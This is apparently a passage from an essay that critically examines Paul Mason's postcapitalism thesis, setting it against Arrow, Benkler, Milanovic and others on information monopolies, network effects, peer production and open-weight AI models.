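The labour theory of value matters for the claim that profits must fall across the whole economy as labour disappears. In ordinary economics, the owner of a factory without workers can still earn a return if the machines, the land or the energy supply is scarce. So readers have little reason to expect profits to vanish along with jobs unless they accept the labour theory, and even then only if work disappears faster than machines and materials get cheaper.

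## Information monopolies, network effects and peer production

Premises 4 to 6 concern how firms respond to cheap copying and whether those responses can last. Milanovic finds three defences in Mason's account. Firms build monopolies, as Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have done. They use state power to strengthen intellectual property, as Disney and the record companies have done. They also start charging for things people used to do for one another for free. Mason thinks all three must eventually fail, and that collaborative production outside the market will grow in their place.

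### Monopoly and the sale of everyday life

In Mason's account, Apple's monopoly over recordings depends on copyright. Amazon, another of his examples, has a monopoly over the data its customers generate. Google also has a monopoly over data. In Prospect's *Paul Mason's guide to a post-capitalist future* (2015), Mason points out that Google can see what everyone is searching for, while its users cannot see one another's searches. Google does not need copyright to protect those records because it can keep them secret.

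Mason told Prospect it was logical to suggest that "none of these monopolies can survive". Four years later, in *The new spirit of postcapitalism*, he counted seven technology monopolies among the world's ten most valuable companies and wrote that monopoly and rent-seeking had begun to look like permanent needs of the private sector. In October 2025, in *The artificial intelligence bubble, the debt crisis and the threat of war*, Mason (2025) still described how Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft earn part of their revenue from monopoly. Nothing in those ten years suggests that the monopolies are failing, though ten years is a short time in a theory of fifty-year waves. Apple's download shop did fade, as Mason's argument implies it should, but the company did not decline with it.

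Mason argues that people would not tolerate the sale of everyday life. If firms had to charge for every human contact, he writes, the law would need to punish free kisses as it once punished poaching (p. 175). Milanovic thinks this misjudges people, because living under capitalism for so long has shaped them so thoroughly that neighbours would charge each other for minding the children even if every factory closed. He offers this as an observation about human nature and gives no data for it. He also notes that Mason's idea resembles Rosa Luxemburg's prediction, made before the First World War and still unfulfilled, that capitalism would run out of the non-capitalist surroundings it needs to expand into.

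Mason gave a better reply than the one about kissing when he told Prospect that capitalism could well colonise personal relationships, but that people selling each other lifts and massages would not make "a high-value economy". He takes this point from the French theorist André Gorz. It seems plausible, since an electrician's spare half hour is worth about the same whether or not an app sells it. But if it is right, the result is a poor sort of capitalism that could last a long time, which is a weaker conclusion than Mason's.

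### Arrow's trade-off

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether free competition would direct the right amount of effort to invention. Without legal protection, an inventor can hardly sell information, because any buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller (p. 615). Property rights solve that problem but create another, because once the information exists, the best use of it is to give it to everyone who can benefit, and any price above the cost of sending it means that some people go without. Yet a price of zero "provides no incentive for investment in research" (p. 617). A patent therefore encourages more invention by restricting the use of what people have already invented.

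Mason infers that full use of information rules out both absolute property rights and a free market. The conclusion about property rights more or less follows, because if exclusive rights cause under-use, full use requires weaker rights, or at least a way of charging that turns nobody away. But Arrow's finding doesn't justify ruling out a free market in general, since it applies to the market for information and not to the markets for bread, labour and microchips.

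Arrow thought the market fails here. He proposed that the government, or some other body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", pay for research (p. 623). He added that this already happened to some extent, since universities, governments and private individuals had carried out most of the basic research. They did so in capitalist countries, so public money can take one kind of information out of the market without ending wages, private ownership or markets in general.

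Arrow's work supports Mason's argument on two other points. He argued that the law can only partly protect information, because using it reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change firms (p. 615). He also showed that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than an inventor who licenses to competing firms, which lends some support to Mason's claim that permanent monopoly would end technological progress.

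Suppose a machine part costs £60 to make, a new design would cut this to £50, and 100 − p customers will buy at £p. If many firms compete to make the part, they sell 40 at £60 each. The inventor can charge them a royalty of £10 a part, which leaves the price unchanged and brings in £400. If instead one firm has a monopoly and invents the design itself, its most profitable price falls from £80 to £75, its sales rise from 20 to 25, and its profit rises from £400 to £625. The design is worth only £225 to the monopolist because it was already making £400 without the new design.

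So Arrow gives a reason to expect monopoly to slow progress, though not to stop it. But the inventor in the competitive case also relies on a royalty, and collecting it requires a property right. The example therefore supports competition among manufacturers combined with ownership of the design, which is quite different from Mason's programme.

### Network effects

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A messaging app with 10 users can connect 45 pairs of people, and one with 100 users can connect 4,950. The hundredth person to join gives 99 others someone new to talk to, and none of them pays for the benefit. Economists call a benefit to people outside a transaction a positive externality.

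An employer clearly owns what its factory produces, but Mason argues that ownership of the usefulness a network's members create together is not settled in advance. He told Prospect that he agrees with the French economist Yann Moulier-Boutang that the whole question of 21st-century capitalism is who captures the externalities. The users could have a claim because they make the network valuable, but the company that runs it currently takes most of the money.

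The company can do this because the same effect protects it. If a rival copied the messaging app perfectly and charged nothing, the copy would start with no users, so anyone who wanted to reach those 100 people would still join the original. Free copying of the software does not produce the competition that premise 2 requires. Abolishing copyright would not help either, because the original's advantage is its users. The critic in New Left Review makes a similar point against Mason's enthusiasm for networks, writing that network effects have helped technology companies become "towering edifices" with despotic power inside their own domains.

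In *Entrevista a Paul Mason* (Bellver, 2018), Mason asks why there is one Facebook and not ten, and blames regulators for not enforcing competition law. If they did, he says, the price of much of what Google, Amazon and Facebook sell would collapse. Regulators are partly responsible, and Coyle noted in 2015 that the European Union was starting to challenge Google and Amazon as it had once challenged Microsoft. But ten separate Facebooks would each be less useful than a single one, unless the law made them exchange messages as telephone companies exchange calls. Facebook's users also already pay nothing. The company sells advertising, and competition could lower the price of that, but there is no reason for it to fall to zero, because people's attention is limited.

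Network effects can also entrench nonprofit projects. Some of Wikipedia's readers become editors, and the articles they add attract more readers, which makes it very hard for a commercial encyclopedia to compete.

### Benkler and peer production

In *Peer production, the commons, and the future of the firm*, Benkler (2017) defines peer production by three features: the people who do the work also decide what needs doing; they have varied motives, which may include money; and nobody governs the project by virtue of owning it or employing the others. Wikipedia's editors, for example, choose which articles to write or correct. Programmers around the world, some volunteers and some paid by companies, maintain the Linux operating system under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code.

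Benkler argues that cheap communication and widely owned computers made peer production possible by letting people coordinate their work without a firm. The same changes also produced Uber and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people small sums for tasks that someone else has defined, so they only partly explain peer production. Benkler adds that much of what skilled people know is hard to write down, and therefore hard to specify in a contract and pay for. Offering money can even weaken people's other motives for contributing. Peer production therefore does best where the problem is uncertain, the work is creative and the equipment is cheap. He expects firms to keep carrying out innovation that needs a lot of capital in one place.

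Mason's main evidence is Apache, free software for running websites, which over twenty years beat Microsoft's product in a market central to the company's plans. Mason says an economist who predicted this in 1996 would have been ridiculed.

Benkler thinks that peer production can coexist with capitalist firms, and Mason denies it. The evidence so far favours Benkler. By the mid-2000s IBM was earning more than $2 billion a year from Linux-related business, and it paid some of its own staff to work on free software. Mason can answer that free products still destroy markets. In his Prospect interview he called Wikipedia "a $3bn hole in the advertising world", meaning roughly what it could earn by selling advertisements. But advertisers can spend that money elsewhere, and free server software lowers costs for every firm that uses it, which may well raise profits, as the free machine does in Boffy's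 reading of Marx.

Milanovic doubts that the work is outside the market. He argues that people write code or essays for free partly to get noticed and be paid later, and he gives Mason's own book as an example. This is probably true of many contributors, and Benkler's definition allows for it. But it weakens Mason's argument less than Milanovic supposes, because a program that someone wrote to impress an employer is still free to everyone else. A bigger problem for Mason is that contributors need an income. As long as most of them get it from ordinary jobs, peer production depends on the economy that Mason expects it to replace.

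### Is it growing?

Besides Wikipedia, Mason points to time banks, parallel currencies and co-operatives. Coyle saw some signs of growth in 2015, including the relative success of the Bristol Pound, a local currency. But people, including Coyle, had been forecasting a boom in grass-roots organisations since the 1990s, and she wanted more systematic evidence. Because unpaid work has no price, the New Left Review critic asks whether it might be measured in something other than money. Hours of unpaid editing or programming would be one candidate. Reader counts would be less useful, because an encyclopedia can gain readers while losing contributors.

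Mason has since told Bellver that Madrid had about 800 projects he would call postcapitalist, including anarchist bakeries, community gardens and hackers' workshops. Barcelona, according to Mason, had more than 4,800 registered co-operative businesses in 2019, and the city had set aside 22 staff and €16 million over four years to encourage such work. That is €4 million a year, compared with the €1 billion it spent each year on goods and services. The figures show that the projects exist, but they don't show a trend. Many co-operatives also sell what they make and pay wages, so they change who owns a business without taking it out of the market.

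Kevin Carson, an anarchist writer, defends Mason in C4SS's *Paul Mason and His Critics (Such As They Are)*. Carson argues that Mason claims only that the seeds of a new system exist, just as money and credit existed in medieval Europe long before capitalism did. He sees Uber and Airbnb as attempts to fence in the new economy, and says Mason expects them to fail. This is a fair account of Mason, and it answers critics who think he mistakes Uber for socialism. But it also makes the claim very hard to test, because feudal Europe had many marginal institutions that never became the basis of a new system, and no one at the time could have known which ones would.

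Carson supplies a mechanism that Mason lacks. He argues that patents are enforceable because a few firms make a few designs for a few large retailers. Cheap computer-controlled machine tools, he says, would let hundreds of thousands of neighbourhood workshops make copies, and no patent holder could sue them all. One of his precedents, the independent workshops of Shenzhen, somewhat weakens his argument, because he says corporations outsource production to them. Workshops also wouldn't weaken platforms whose strength comes from their membership.

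### Open-weight AI models

AI is a newer test. Some companies, like Zhipu, publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. The best of these models are only months behind the best closed ones, whose makers keep the weights secret.

This supports Mason's view that a monopoly over any particular piece of information is fragile. A company that keeps its model's weights secret can expect a free model of similar quality to appear within months. But it can release a better model in the meantime, and so hold a series of short monopolies instead of one long one. Inventors in Romer's model hold patents that never expire, but firms may need much less protection than that.

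Open-weight models are poor evidence for premise 6. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, built its Kimi models, decided what they should do and paid for the training. This is not peer production by Benkler's definition, though what programmers do with the weights afterwards may be. Moonshot's role also fits his expectation that firms will keep the work that needs a lot of capital. A capitalist process can produce a free product, but the supply lasts only while some company sees an advantage in giving its work away.

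### A prediction or a condition?

Mason claims that an information economy cannot be capitalist, but he concedes in PostCapitalism that a stable "cognitive capitalism" might emerge. He told Prospect in the month of publication that a successful information capitalism was possible but unlikely. He also denied that everything must become free, and said there was room for several business models between monopoly and freedom.

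In October 2025 Mason restated his argument from ten years earlier. Information technology would either produce an "ultra-monopolised capitalism" that drained the life from other businesses or, where people could defeat the monopolies, allow "islands" of non-profit work based on sharing. If the left promoted the islands, it could design a route beyond an economy dominated by markets. This conditional version of the thesis is more defensible. It is also gloomier than the 2015 book in one respect, because it leaves out the stable mix of firms, markets and collaboration that Mason had conceded was possible. That mix is fairly close to what exists around Linux.

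Simon Horton, reviewing the book for an LSE blog, says that Mason briefly considers a stable information capitalism but dismisses it because of climate change, ageing populations and debt. Those are serious problems, but they have little to do with the price of information goods such as music files. Horton also objects that capitalism has always coexisted with abundance, since the world grows enough food for everyone and many people still go hungry. The comparison is loose, because each meal costs something to produce, but it shows that abundance alone does not weaken property rights.

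Much the same answer applies to the charge of technological determinism. Mason gave his critics grounds for it when he told Bellver that in Marx's notebooks technology destroys capitalism, and that it is as simple as that. But in the same interview he said that a smooth transition would take a social struggle and a role for the state. In a passage of the book that the P2P Foundation reproduces, he wants the state to behave "more like the staff of Wikipedia", nurturing new forms of work until they can run by themselves. This programme would be unnecessary if technology could bring about the transition alone. Mason is a determinist about the pressure on prices but, at least in these passages, not about the outcome. Coyle, who expects capitalism to reinvent itself "in messy, incremental ways", disagrees with him mainly about how likely capitalism is to end.

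### Mason on AI in 2025

Mason writes that his thesis "never rested on the achievement of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), by which he means a machine that can out-think humans. He is right about copying, since ordinary computers and networks were enough to make it nearly free. But the same essay's core argument includes the claim that information technology destroys old tasks without creating enough new ones for people to do. That claim may well depend on how capable AI becomes.

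Mason's essay in The New World the following month, *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, sets out the disagreement among economists. Some expect AI to create new jobs, as earlier technologies did, while others expect work to shift towards care and other personal services. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages could collapse if human workers can manage tasks only up to a certain complexity while AI faces no such ceiling. Only Korinek and Suh's scenario leads to the breakdown Mason describes, and it assumes very capable machines.

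The New World proposes to "erode the property rights of information owners". It argues that society should reward the people who create knowledge, though less lavishly than American AI companies do now, and then treat the knowledge as a public good. Mason cites Arrow in support, saying that the purpose of intellectual property is to create an artificial scarcity of information. In Arrow's paper, the purpose is to pay for invention, and the scarcity is a side effect.

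Paying creators and then freeing the result is a respectable idea, and it would avoid the under-use that worried Arrow. The essay does not specify who would pay, how they would set the amount, or whether they would pay before or after the work. Timing matters a great deal for AI because, while a songwriter might wait for a reward, a company training a large model has to pay for chips and electricity first. Investors will not advance that money if they expect the state to take the weights and decide later what they were worth. Even if the weights were treated as a public good, someone would still have to pay for the computers that run them.

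Arrow wrote that paying inventors by results puts great risk on them, while covering their costs gives them little reason to be careful, and that a public funder has no good way to tell how much research is enough (pp. 623–4). He suggested varied contracts with individuals as well as firms, and research institutes funded by industry, government and charity. None of this is impossible for AI, but it would be expensive, as Anthropic's spending on computing shows. Governments are the obvious candidates to fund the next model, but Mason had argued a month earlier that they were too deep in debt to rescue the investors in the current one.
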